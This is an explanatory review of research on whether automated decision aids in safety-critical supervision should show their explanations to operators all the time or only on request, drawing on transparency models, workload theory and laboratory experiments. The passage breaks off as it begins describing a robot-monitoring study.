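# Always-on or on-demand explanations for operators of safety-critical automation

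## What is being decided when an automated system explains itself to an operator?

People now supervise aircraft, ships, power plants and uncrewed vehicles through software that recommends actions or carries them out. Some of this software can also explain what it is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen next. These explanations are for the operator, who supervises the system and can accept, reject or override what it does. Reading them takes attention that the operator may need for the traffic, the reactor or the map. So a designer has to decide whether the explanation stays on the display, appears only when the operator asks for it, or appears when a rule in the system triggers it.

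A laboratory task in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) illustrates that choice. Students were shown a pair of uncrewed vehicles on each of 150 missions and asked to send the better one. Each vehicle has scores for the time it needs to reach the search area, how easily third parties could discover it, and the fuel it will burn, and lower is better on all three. The weights given to the scores change from mission to mission. With weights of 80, 10 and 10 per cent, one score almost decides which vehicle is better, but with 40, 40 and 20 the operator has to compare the vehicles on two scores at once. Symbols on the map mark conditions such as rain, and a symbol on a vehicle's path raises or lowers one of its scores.

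A decision aid, the Recommender, makes the same calculations and proposes one vehicle as Plan A and the other as Plan B. It picks the right vehicle on 80 per cent of missions. The operator has about half a minute to accept Plan A or switch to Plan B.

With no explanation, the screen shows only the map, the scores, the weights and the recommendation, so an operator who doubts the advice has to redo the arithmetic. Even the sparsest screen in the experiments, the "low transparency" condition, explained a little. It included a table with larger rows for the more heavily weighted scores, which showed how the Recommender ranked their importance.

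An always-on explanation, which designers also call "push", adds details of the Recommender's calculations. The table now marks which vehicle the Recommender rated better and poorer on each score. Beside it, three bar graphs show which map conditions went into each calculation, how much each one added or subtracted, and the resulting score. If rain lies on the first vehicle's path but the Recommender left it out of the fuel calculation, the rain symbol is missing from that vehicle's fuel bar. An operator who compares the graph with the map can spot the omission without working through the whole calculation. The operator still has to decide whether an error changes which vehicle is better. On a tenth of the missions with correct advice, the researchers planted an error too small to do so.

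An on-demand ("pull") explanation adds a "yes" button to the sparse screen. The operator can press it at any point in the mission to bring up the graphs, or never press it. Tatasciore and colleagues call this adaptable transparency, meaning that the operator chooses case by case between a less and a more detailed display.

The Recommender does the same calculation and gives the same advice on all three screens. The designer is deciding how to divide the operator's attention among the advice, the reasons for it and the evidence that could show it to be wrong.

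### What the operator is doing

In supervisory control, automation handles a task from moment to moment while a person watches, intervenes when necessary and keeps the final say. The person's job varies considerably. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments and sorted them by what the person had to do. In six, people responded to proposals, as in the vehicle task or when software suggests to an air traffic controller a way to keep two aircraft apart. In five, including one set of experiments with licensed nuclear operators, they monitored the automation and took over when something went wrong. In the remaining six, they only watched, for instance from inside a self-driving car.

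A proposal arrives at a definite moment and stays open until the operator answers, so the operator knows when to read its explanation, but someone watching a continuous process has no such cue. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* describes this kind of work, in which attention drifts during long routine stretches and then a rare hazard suddenly demands a great deal of it. The operator may have the least time to read an explanation when it would be most useful.

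Workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that their current tasks take up. According to *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization*, people make more errors when they have too much to do and also when they have so little to do that their vigilance drops.

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. In the vehicle task, an operator would notice the rain symbol, understand that rain worsens the fuel score, and foresee that the vehicle will burn more fuel than the Recommender allowed for. This three-part definition comes from Endsley's 1995 work, and Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, found it in all 14 systematic reviews they examined. The concept has critics, one of whom called it "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities".

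Sanneman and Shah (2022) point out in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* that awareness of what the AI is doing is only part of awareness of the whole situation. An explanation could therefore improve an operator's understanding of the Recommender while drawing their eyes away from the map.

Trust is an attitude. The usual definition, which Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, take from Lee and See, is the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is behaviour: acting on the automation's advice or leaving a task to it. The two can come apart. An operator with no time to check may accept advice without trusting it much. (Some researchers keep "reliance" for doing nothing when no alarm sounds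 and use "compliance" for acting when one does; the broader sense covers both.)

Sanneman and Shah argue that explanations should align operators' trust with what the system can do, and note that work on explainable AI often aims to raise trust instead. Calibrated trust rises and falls with how reliable the automation is in the case at hand. Too much trust makes automation bias more likely, where the operator relies on the advice instead of checking the evidence, while too little leads operators to reject good advice.

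In research on explanations, automation transparency is how far the display shows what the automation is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. The word also has an opposite meaning in engineering. Van de Merwe and colleagues explain that a remote-control system is called "transparent" when it seems to the user that no machine stands between them and the task.

### The three levels of the SAT model

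Eight of the 17 experiments in that review used displays based on the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. Chen, Procci and colleagues developed the model at the US Army Research Laboratory and described it in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). They took Endsley's three parts of situation awareness and asked what an automated agent would have to show to support each one. They worked through the model's levels for a planner that coordinates several uncrewed vehicles. A follow-up paper, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), describes the display of a robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad.

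| SAT level | What the display shows | Vehicle planner | Squad robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals and actions | Current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions | The goal of the plan, each vehicle's role and its route | Location, current goal and remaining resources |
| 2. Reasoning | Reasons for those actions and the constraints behind them | Icon size for how soon each vehicle can arrive, icon opacity for how well it suits the task | The main "motivator" of the current plan, such as saving time |
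| 3. Projected outcomes | Predicted consequences, chance of success and uncertainty | Time to complete the objectives and probability of success | Expected resource use and time of arrival |

The planner's second level can help operators by adding the reasoning behind a plan. An operator might suspect a fault if the plan doesn't use the closest vehicle. If that vehicle's icon also shows a poor fit, the operator can see at a glance that it lacks the equipment for the job.

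Although the levels are numbered, an operator does not have to go through them in order. Chen and colleagues point out that in an urgent case it may be enough to know the proposed action and its likely outcome, without the reasoning. Most experiments have not tested this kind of selection. All 17 studies in van de Merwe and colleagues' review compared less transparency with more, usually by adding one kind of information to another, so a difference in results between two such displays may come from the kind of information added or simply from the quantity.

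Labels also vary between studies. In the vehicle task, Tatasciore and colleagues and *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* compare level 1 with all three levels together. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* starts from a "medium" display with levels 1 and 2, so its "high" display adds only level 3. Researchers even disagree about the boundaries between levels. Chen and colleagues put an agent's goals at level 1, while Sanneman and Shah put them at level 2 because a goal can explain an action.

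### Three choices that studies often mix

"Always-on or on-demand" sounds like one decision, but it tends to arrive bundled with two others.

One decision is how much to explain. The SAT levels describe the content of an explanation, and Sanneman and Shah add that quantity includes both how much the operator receives in a single communication and how often communications arrive. A design can be modest in one and excessive in the other. The effect of adding information is also hard to separate from the effect of the advice when a screen gains a recommendation and its reasons together. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, therefore varied the recommendation and the supporting information separately.

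The design also determines who controls when an explanation appears. The designer decides this in advance for an always-on display, while the operator decides with an on-demand display, which Vered, Howe and colleagues (2020) call "demand-driven transparency" in the title of *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents*. In a system-triggered design, a rule or model triggers the explanation. The 2018 SAT paper, for example, mentions agents that report critical information as it arises. The question also arises outside military laboratories. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), a study of software that steers ships clear of collisions, proposes that future work should let supervisors request explanations only when they need them.

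Timing is another separate choice. An explanation can come before the operator has to act, while they are deciding, or afterwards. In one of the two vehicle experiments, operators studied the map for six seconds, rated the mission's difficulty and chose their level of detail before any advice appeared. In the other, they could press the button at any time while deciding. Both experiments gave feedback after each mission on whether the Recommender and the operator had been right. This helps operators learn how far to trust the aid, but it comes too late for the mission just flown. *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI* (2026) argues that timing has effects of its own, because early information can anchor the reasoning that follows. It is a theory paper and does not identify which moment would suit a ship's officer or a controller.

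These choices are hard to separate in an experiment. An operator who has the button but never presses it works with the sparse screen for the whole session, just like someone in the low-transparency condition. Another who presses it every time sees nearly what the always-on group sees, a little later. So when researchers compare the button with the always-on display, they change who is in control, how much explanation people see, and when they see it. A cleaner test of control would show a second group the same details the button group saw, on the same missions and at the same moments, without giving them the choice.

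### How researchers measure the outcome

The standard workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. After a block of work, people rate six scales from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), effort, frustration and performance. For each of the 15 possible pairs of scales, they then pick the one that contributed more to their workload. A scale's weight is the number of times they pick it. The overall score, also from 0 to 100, is the sum of the ratings, each multiplied by its weight, divided by 15. If someone rates mental demand at 80 and picks it in all five of its pairs, it adds 5 × 80 / 15, or about 27 points, to the score.

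One workload rating for a whole block of missions cannot show which missions were hard. In their second experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues therefore used the Air Traffic Workload Input Technique, giving operators five seconds after every mission to rate their workload from 1 to 10. Other researchers add a secondary task and check whether performance on it drops as the main task gets harder.

The best-supported way to measure situation awareness is to ask people questions with right and wrong answers. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers freeze a simulation at unpredictable moments to ask them. Sanneman and Shah give the example of an engineer supervising a planetary rover, who might be asked what the battery level is, how much power the rover will need to reach the next site, and whether enough will be left for the science task there. In the Situation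 Present Assessment Method (SPAM), researchers ask questions while the work continues and also time the answers. Moens and colleagues recommend SAGAT as current best practice, though a freeze is awkward in live operations. They are warier of questionnaires in which people rate their own awareness, since these seem to measure confidence and workload instead.

Eye tracking records where people look and for how long. It can show that an operator looked at an explanation, which no questionnaire can establish, but not that they understood it. The recordings are also ambiguous, since a long look at a bar graph might mean careful checking or confusion. Moens and colleagues discuss them as a measure of situation awareness, while van de Merwe and colleagues count them among the measures of workload.

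In trust questionnaires, people rate how much they agree with statements. Tatasciore and colleagues used six items on a five-point scale, such as "I believe the Recommender is a competent performer". *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* uses the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale and averages ratings from 1 to 7. Such an average measures how much people trust a system, but to tell whether that trust is calibrated, researchers need to compare it with how reliable the system was.

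Operators' behaviour gives a more direct check. The hit rate is the share of correct advice that the operator accepts, and the correct rejection rate is the share of wrong advice that the operator rejects. Researchers need both rates because someone who accepts Plan A every time has a perfect hit rate and sends the right vehicle on 80 per cent of missions, but has a correct rejection rate of zero. Researchers also use the two rates to calculate sensitivity (d′), which is how well the operator tells right advice from wrong, and response bias (c), which is how far the operator leans towards agreeing.

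The correct rejection rate, which measures how often operators catch bad advice, matters most for safety but is noisier than the hit rate because it is based on fewer decisions. In a block of 50 missions with an aid that is right 80 per cent of the time, about 40 recommendations are correct and 10 are wrong. One changed decision moves an operator's hit rate by 2.5 percentage points if the recommendation was correct, or their correct rejection rate by 10 points if it was wrong.

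## Why can an explanation both add to workload and reduce it?

An operator who gets advice without an explanation can either work out how the automation arrived at it or accept it unchecked. An explanation reduces the work for an operator who would have checked the advice, but adds reading for one who would have accepted it anyway.

In the vehicle task, the bar graphs spare operators most of the arithmetic they would need to check the Recommender by hand. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a US Army report by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, describes a similar benefit for military pilots. Pilots who can't tell why an automated system acted, or what it will do next, have to divert attention to working out its state. If they can see what the system monitors and which thresholds it applies, they have fewer possibilities to consider and less reason to keep checking that it still works.

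Vogl and colleagues also describe how an explanation adds work by giving the operator another panel to scan and another channel to process. The operator has to look away from something else, read the text or graph, and reconcile it with the map, the instruments and the advice. This takes longer when they disagree, as with the missing rain symbol. Explanations are provided so that operators can do this checking, and a higher workload rating can therefore mean that they are checking more.

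Suppose checking a recommendation by hand takes 20 seconds, and reading an explanation that answers the same question takes 8. The explanation then saves 12 seconds on each check the operator would have made by hand. But an operator who reads every explanation saves time overall only if they would otherwise have checked more than 40 per cent of the recommendations by hand. If they would have checked fewer, the explanations add work, though the operator also checks more of the recommendations.

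Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether the effort of checking an AI's answers affects how much people rely on them. In five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, explanations made no difference to how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers. On harder mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they had an explanation, and the improvement was larger when the explanation was easy to understand. Higher pay for correct answers also made people more careful.

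Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that many earlier experiments found no such benefit because checking the explanation was about as hard as doing the task. In one experiment, people guessed the calories in a photographed meal. The AI's explanation listed the meal's ingredients, but guessing the calories in each and adding them up took about as much effort as guessing the total.

Unlike people solving a maze, operators usually have other things to watch, so how much an explanation adds to their workload also depends on what else needs their attention.

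### Competition for the same mental resources

In 1973 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described attention as a general pool of mental effort. If that were the whole story, a text panel and a spoken message of equal difficulty would cost an operator the same. Kahneman noticed, however, that some tasks interfere with each other more than their difficulty can account for. Wickens, in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, sets out an alternative, multiple resource theory, in which people have several partly separate resources and two tasks interfere more when they need the same ones. The resources differ along four dimensions:

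- **Stage:** perceiving and thinking use different resources from choosing and carrying out an action.
- **Code:** spatial material uses different resources from words.
- **Modality:** hearing uses different resources from seeing.
- **Visual channel:** people read text and recognise symbols with focal vision, mostly at the centre of gaze. They sense movement and orientation with ambient vision, across the whole visual field.

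Wickens uses these dimensions to score the interference between two tasks from 0 to 8. Each task counts 0 if it is automatic, 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is difficult. The pair gets another point for each of the four dimensions on which the tasks overlap. In the illustrative ratings below, map watching and radio listening both count as difficult.

| Explanation | Other task | Difficulty | Overlap | Total |
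|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text panel | Watching a map | 2 + 2 | 3 (stage, modality, visual channel) | 7 |
| Simple bar graph | Watching a map | 1 + 2 | 4 (all four) | 7 |
| Spoken message | Watching a map | 2 + 2 | 1 (stage) | 5 |
| Spoken message | Listening to the radio | 2 + 2 | 3 (stage, code, modality) | 7 |

The simple graph is easier to understand than the text, but it is spatial, so it competes with the map for the operator's attention and total workload is the same for both. Speech leaves the operator's eyes free, but that helps little if the operator already has to listen to the radio.

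Designers can use such scores to compare displays, but Wickens warns that they cannot show whether performance will be acceptable. They also don't show which of the two tasks will suffer. In a driving simulator, a version of the model accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in how drivers responded to hazards across nine combinations of road and in-vehicle task. It predicted lane keeping poorly, partly because drivers protected their lane keeping at the expense of the other tasks. An operator could protect the main task in the same way by ignoring the explanation. The opposite can also happen when people become so absorbed in one source of information that they neglect the rest.

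Where an explanation appears may also affect how much workload it adds. People easily confuse similar material, such as two sets of digits, so a column of the automation's scores beside a column of raw scores could cause mistakes. By contrast, different features of a single object can support two tasks at once. The vehicle planner in the SAT paper applies this by showing a vehicle's suitability through the opacity of its icon, where the operator is already looking.

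### Underload, optimum and overload

According to Wickens, multiple resource theory contributes most when several tasks together exceed a person's capacity, and overlap between tasks matters less when some capacity is left. de Waard (1996), in *The measurement of drivers' mental workload*, uses a finer scale that also covers having too little to do. In region D, drowsiness or boredom impairs performance. In A1, people maintain their performance by making an effort to stay alert. They cope easily in A2, the optimum, and still perform well in A3, but only by trying harder. Performance declines in B and reaches its minimum in C, which is overload.

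Reading an explanation takes effort before it saves any, so an operator needs some spare capacity to benefit. Operators near the optimum have that capacity. In A3, an explanation helps if it replaces a reconstruction the operator would otherwise have to do, but one that only adds reading can push them into B. In B and C, operators have little capacity to read or reconstruct anything, so probably only something they can take in at a glance will help.

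In quiet periods, reading an explanation adds little to the operator's workload and might help keep them engaged. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* warns that underload can be as disastrous as overload. But the operator also has little to reconstruct in quiet periods, so an explanation saves less work. All of this is inference from a model that de Waard applied to driving.

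Vogl and colleagues used the region model and multiple resource theory to predict that showing pilots more about the automation would lower their workload. In their experiment with 24 Army aviators, workload rose instead. Either result is consistent with the theories, because the change in workload depends on whether the pilots had been spending more effort dealing with uncertainty about the automation than the new display required. The theories include both kinds of effort but don't specify which is greater.

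De Waard studied a system that gave drivers messages about their traffic violations. Twenty-seven people drove in a simulator with and without it, and reported more effort when it was on. They also had to change how they drove, so the extra effort may not have come from the messages themselves. In another study, drivers reported more effort after taking a sedating antihistamine than after a placebo, though the drive was no harder. A workload rating can therefore rise because a person is fighting drowsiness, not only because they have too much to do.

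Operators can also move between workload regions during a single shift. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) describes a submarine technician who has to review an AI's reasoning about possible cyberattacks. The technician's load rises when the boat is near the surface, surrounded by other vessels or manoeuvring often, which is also when a real intrusion would do the most damage. An explanation panel that suited the technician an hour earlier could therefore become a burden when it is most needed. The paper presents a design concept, and its rules for estimating load still need testing against how well crews review alerts.

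Most of this theory is older than the AI systems that operators now supervise. In *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, Schrills and Franke (2026) argue that such systems extend the earlier research on automation without invalidating it. For instance, if a neural network controls the heating, people may find it harder to tell when and why the heater will come on, but they had the same difficulty with earlier automation.

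### When operators look at an explanation, and when they ask for one

An explanation can save work only if the operator looks at it. The SEEV model, named after salience, effort, expectancy and value, predicts where people will look. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, added it to NASA software that simulates pilots. The chance that a person will attend to an area of the display is

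P = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

where the capital letters describe the display and the situation, and the small letters are the weights given to them. Salience (S) is how strongly something catches the eye, such as a flashing alert. Effort (EF) is the work of moving attention there, and it is the only term that lowers the chance of looking. In this software it depends on the angle from the current point of gaze, so a panel 30 degrees away scores 0.33 and one at 90 degrees or more scores 1. Expectancy (EX) is how often the information changes.

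Value (V) is the importance of the tasks that the area serves, or how serious it would be to miss something there. In an example from Gore and colleagues, a pilot gives avoiding a collision a weight of 0.8 and keeping speed and heading a weight of 0.2. The front window has a relevance of 0.6 to the first task and 0.1 to the second, so its value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.5. By the same arithmetic, an explanation that served only a task with a weight of 0.2 could not have a value above 0.2, however relevant it was to that task.

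The model fits pilots' eye movements well. In a realistic simulation of a Boeing 747 cockpit, Wickens, Sebok and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between its predictions and where pilots looked. In a study by Wickens, Goh and colleagues, a related model based on expected value accounted for 94 per cent of the variance in pilots' scanning. These studies measured where pilots looked, so they are weaker evidence about how carefully people read.

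Under this model, operators will probably look at explanations less often if the advice is usually right, because they will seldom find anything unexpected. An always-on panel may still catch their eye when something changes, but an unopened on-demand explanation can't unless the system signals that it is worth opening.

People don't weigh effort against value perfectly. In *Supervisory sampling and control* (Sheridan and Rouse, 1972), participants did a prediction task in which each new sample of information had a cost. They tended to avoid long prediction intervals even when those were optimal, which suggests that they sampled too often despite the cost.

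Tatasciore and colleagues used theories of this kind to predict the effect of the on-demand button. An operator who chooses the more detailed display presumably expects it to be valuable, and people process information more thoroughly when they expect that. They therefore predicted that operators would read a requested explanation more carefully than one that was on the screen anyway. Operators would then use the advice more accurately, in particular by rejecting wrong advice more often.

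This prediction could fail even if the theory of attention is right. An operator who asks for an explanation on a difficult mission might have read an always-on explanation just as carefully, and skimmed it on easy missions. The button would then remove the cases in which people skim, without making anyone read more carefully. Operators also have to know when they need help, and wrong advice that looks right gives them no reason to ask. Tatasciore and colleagues acknowledge that people may misjudge how difficult a mission is or how well they are doing.

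They also predicted that the button would raise workload, because deciding when to use it takes mental capacity. Vogl and colleagues describe a similar burden for pilots who must approve each transfer of a task to the automation. Every prompt requires attention, a judgement and a response, and these small decisions can add up in a busy cockpit. Deciding whether to ask for an explanation may be especially demanding, because judging whether advice is doubtful is already part of checking it. Both predictions could be true, since operators might read requested explanations more carefully and still find the work harder overall.

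### An illustrative hour of advice

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the operator's reading habits. Suppose an aid gives 60 pieces of advice an hour and each explanation takes 8 seconds to read. With an on-demand display, the operator takes 1 second to decide whether to ask for each explanation and 1 more to request it. Operators ask for 41 per cent of the explanations, the average in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiments. The other figures are illustrative.

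| Design | Calculation | Seconds per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Always-on, operator reads all | 60 × 8 | 480 |
| On-demand, operator requests 41% | 60 × 1 + 24.6 × (1 + 8) | about 281 |
| Always-on, operator reads 40% | 24 × 8 | 192 |

On these figures, the on-demand design saves operators more than three minutes an hour compared with reading every always-on explanation. But the always-on design takes less time if operators read fewer than about 59 per cent of its explanations. The on-demand design takes longer than reading everything if operators request more than about 78 per cent of the explanations.

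This calculation also assumes that ignoring a visible panel takes no time. If operators spend a second deciding whether to read each always-on explanation, the total for reading 40 per cent of them rises from 192 to 252 seconds. Most of the remaining difference from the on-demand design is the time spent making requests, so a button saves time only if it leads people to read less.

An explanation's length also affects workload. Conklin and colleagues use the length of an AI's written reasoning to predict how long a person will need to review it. If each explanation took a minute to read, all 60 would fill the hour, while the on-demand design would require about 26 minutes of reading. They also cite an average of 4,484 alerts a day for teams that monitor computer security. Even at 8 seconds each, reading an explanation for every alert would take almost ten hours.

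Total reading time understates the added workload, because after each explanation the operator has to find their place in the main task again, and something may have changed in the meantime. An operator who reads all 60 explanations spends 13 per cent of the hour looking at them. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) note that many aircraft accidents have happened partly because pilots failed to notice an unexpected, inconspicuous event away from the centre of their gaze.

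The calculation also leaves out clutter, since it adds no time for an unread panel. Such a panel still takes up space and can make other information harder to find. If it slowed the operator by 1.5 seconds for each piece of advice, the always-on design would lose its 89-second advantage in the case where operators read 40 per cent of explanations.

The sum also leaves out the value of catching errors. If the aid is right 80 per cent of the time, 12 of the 60 pieces of advice are wrong. Suppose that reading the explanation for a wrong piece of advice reveals the error half the time. An operator who reads every explanation then catches six errors. One who reads 40 per cent of the always-on explanations at random catches about 2.4, and one who requests 41 per cent at random catches about 2.5. But if the requests include all 12 wrong pieces of advice, the operator catches six errors, as many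 as the one who reads everything, in 281 seconds instead of 480. If the wrong advice looks so plausible that the operator never asks about it, they catch none in the same 281 seconds.

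## Do always-on explanations overload people in laboratory tasks?

Mostly they do not. In most experiments, people who saw more explanation on their screens did not rate their workload higher, and in the vehicle task they rated it lower. The clearest exception is a game in which drones gave spoken explanations while the player was trying to give them orders.

Overload occurs when workload harms performance, so a higher workload rating alone does not show it. In some experiments, people performed worse without rating their workload higher, and in others they rated it higher but performed no worse.

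In nearly all of these experiments, people can't change the display they get. The results are therefore direct evidence about always-on explanations, but only indirect evidence about whether operators would do better with on-demand explanations.

### What the reviews found

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed five studies for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. Transparency did not seem to affect response times or workload ratings. People generally performed better when they could see the reasons for the automation's choices. But in two papers by Wright and colleagues, additional information made performance worse while workload ratings stayed much the same, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the problem. Only one of the five studies measured situation awareness. It improved when the display showed reasons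 and predicted outcomes, but not when the display also showed how uncertain the predictions were.

Van de Merwe and colleagues searched more widely, looking in Scopus, IEEE Xplore and Web of Science for peer-reviewed papers published between 2000 and the start of 2021. The search returned 1,714 results. After removing duplicates and screening titles and abstracts, they read 59 papers in full and kept 17.

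Workload rose in only two of these papers, and neither is strong evidence of overload. In one, people monitoring a squad robot took longer looks at the display when it showed more, possibly just because there was more to read. In the other, people supervising a simple robot on a track gave higher NASA-TLX ratings, mainly for physical demand. The researchers attributed the increase to the extra text. The other papers that reported workload results found no change or a reduction.

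The results for speed are more mixed. Of the experiments in which people responded to proposals, two found faster responses with more transparency, one found slower responses and one found no difference. Several experiments found more accurate decisions with more transparency, and none found less accurate ones.

Van de Merwe and colleagues could only tally these results, because some of the papers gave too few statistics to combine. A tally counts a small experiment as heavily as a large one, and the samples ranged from 10 people to 176. An experiment with few participants can easily miss a real increase in workload, so a result of "no effect" doesn't rule one out. Two other reviews that they summarise, each covering five experiments, were more cautious. One noted a possible increase in workload, based on pupil size in a single study. The other found tests of the transparency models largely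 incomplete or inconclusive.

A meta-analysis avoids some of these problems by combining effect sizes. Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) did this in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*. According to Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, the meta-analysis found that transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed. Transparency also improved situation awareness and made people depend more on the automation. Pharmer and colleagues give no combined figure for workload, so this is mainly evidence about performance.

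The meta-analysis also covers several kinds of transparency. Some displays showed the raw data behind the automation's advice, others showed its confidence in that advice, and in some experiments people learned how the algorithm worked before they started the task. Instructions given beforehand take no attention away from the task, so their benefits can't show that always-on explanations are harmless.

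Pharmer and colleagues' own experiments suggest that these differences matter. Students steered a simulated ship to avoid collisions, helped by an aid that was right about 87 per cent of the time. In the first experiment, they learned beforehand that the aid took the rules of navigation into account, and they followed its advice more often than people in an earlier study. But the aid's algorithm had also changed, so the instructions may not explain all the increase. In the second experiment, half the students also saw the aid's confidence beside each recommendation, and this brought no benefit.

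In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies and reached a less favourable result than Sargent and colleagues. Rajabiyazdi could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average in studies like these, but this does not show that it has no effect. If transparency helps a lot in some tasks and little in others, the average across ten studies will be uncertain even if some of the benefits are real. The two analyses may also differ because they included different studies and measures.

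An average across very different displays and jobs is a poor guide for a particular control room. Experiments that keep the task the same are easier to interpret.

### Six experiments on the vehicle task

Tatasciore and colleagues combined six of their own experiments on the vehicle task, including the two in their 2025 paper. For each outcome, they calculated the difference between the detailed, always-on screen and the sparse one. They gave more weight to experiments with more precise results and used a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between experiments.

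The analysis of decision time excludes one experiment because its design varied how long people had to decide. The analyses of workload, trust and usability exclude another because its participants saw the two screens in random order and rated the whole block at once.

| Outcome | Experiments | Detailed screen compared with sparse screen |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 6 | Higher |
| Correct rejection rate | 6 | No clear difference |
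| Sensitivity (d′) | 6 | Higher |
| Response bias (c) | 6 | Leaned further towards agreeing |
| Time for correct decisions | 5 | Shorter |
| Perceived workload | 5 | Lower |
| Trust | 5 | Higher |
| Usability | 5 | Higher |

This is the best evidence that an always-on explanation can reduce workload. People had more to look at, but they decided faster and found the work easier, probably because with the graphs they didn't have to do arithmetic.

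The accuracy results need more care, because sensitivity can rise without anyone catching more of the automation's errors. The formulas for sensitivity and bias use the hit rate (H) and the share of wrong advice that people accept (F, or one minus the correct rejection rate). The function z converts each rate into a position on the normal curve:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

In one of the six experiments, the hit rate was 88 per cent with the sparse screen and 92 per cent with the detailed one. If people rejected 75 per cent of wrong advice with either screen (an assumed figure), d′ would rise from 1.85 to 2.08, which looks like better judgement, and c would move from −0.25 to −0.37, which means a stronger lean towards agreeing. Over 100 missions with an aid that is right 80 per cent of the time, people would accept about three more pieces of correct advice with the detailed screen.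 They would still accept five of the 20 wrong pieces, so the rise in d′ would be misleading for an operator whose main job is to catch bad advice.

The results also varied between experiments. In the one with the 88 and 92 per cent hit rates, the detailed screen made no significant difference to sensitivity or speed. Participants saw the two screens in random order, and Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that switching between them may have kept people from developing a routine for using the graphs. Participants had also studied the map before the advice appeared, so they may have needed the graphs less.

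In the next experiment, each screen had its own block of 50 missions and there was no preview. People made correct decisions faster with the detailed screen, but the difference in workload was not significant. Practice seems to have mattered, because the detailed screen brought no advantage in sensitivity or speed among people who used the screens in their first block but improved both, with medium to large effects, among those who used them in their third. A short experiment could therefore miss a benefit that appears once people know how to read the display.

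All six experiments come from one research group and use much the same task. Together, they provide good evidence about these bar graphs but little about a paragraph of text or a display of a reactor's automatic sequences.

### More detail compared with none at all

Even the sparse screen in those experiments included some explanation. Gegoff and colleagues tested a screen with none, randomly assigning 142 students to see no added information, a medium amount or a high amount. Each student completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without, which separated the effect of the information from that of the recommendation. The recommendation was right on 82.5 per cent of missions.

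The medium display showed how important each score was and gave the system's final scores for both vehicles as bar graphs. The high display also showed the working behind those scores, as the detailed screen in the other experiments did.

| Added information | Average time for correct decisions | Workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 seconds | 51.3 |
| Medium | 19.9 seconds | 59.3 |
| High | 15.7 seconds | 52.9 |

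Gegoff and colleagues report that increasing the added information from medium to high led to faster decisions and lower workload. Compared with no added information, the two explanation groups together were slower, averaging 17.8 seconds for a correct decision, and had somewhat higher workload, though the workload difference was not statistically significant.

The most detailed display was easier to use than the medium one. Gegoff and colleagues attribute this to its simple symbols, which people could take in quickly. The detailed display may also have made checking easier. Someone who doubted a score on the medium display had to recalculate it from the map, but on the high display a missing symbol could reveal the error. If so, a designer who shortens an explanation by removing the working could make it more tiring to use.

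Part of the extra time may come from the experiment itself. After choosing a vehicle, students in the two explanation groups had three seconds to say whether the system's information had been accurate, while students with no added information just waited. The question gave the explanation groups a reason to check the display even when they already knew which vehicle to send. An operator who wasn't asked it might have read less and decided faster.

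The effect on workload also depended on whether the system gave a recommendation. Students rated their workload higher with the added information than without it when there was no recommendation, but there was no clear difference when there was one. This fits the idea that people work harder with an explanation when they have to make the decision themselves. Without a recommendation, students were also slightly better at judging whether the information was accurate (94 per cent, against 93 per cent with one).

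That extra scrutiny did not lead to better choices. The added information improved accuracy only when it came with a recommendation, and the effect was medium-sized. Gegoff and colleagues had expected the opposite. But their overall test did not show that the benefit depended on having a recommendation, so the finding rests on separate comparisons and needs to be replicated.

The comparison with no added information is more relevant to a designer deciding whether to keep an explanation on display, because it is roughly what an operator sees without pressing the button. Based on these results, an always-on display can make decisions more accurate but adds a few seconds to each one.

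### Watching a robot and talking to drones

People in the vehicle task always had a decision to make, but participants in an early experiment at the US Army Research Laboratory mostly watched. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) asked 45 college students to monitor a small robotic vehicle as it travelled with a squad of soldiers. The students answered questions about what it was doing but did not control it.

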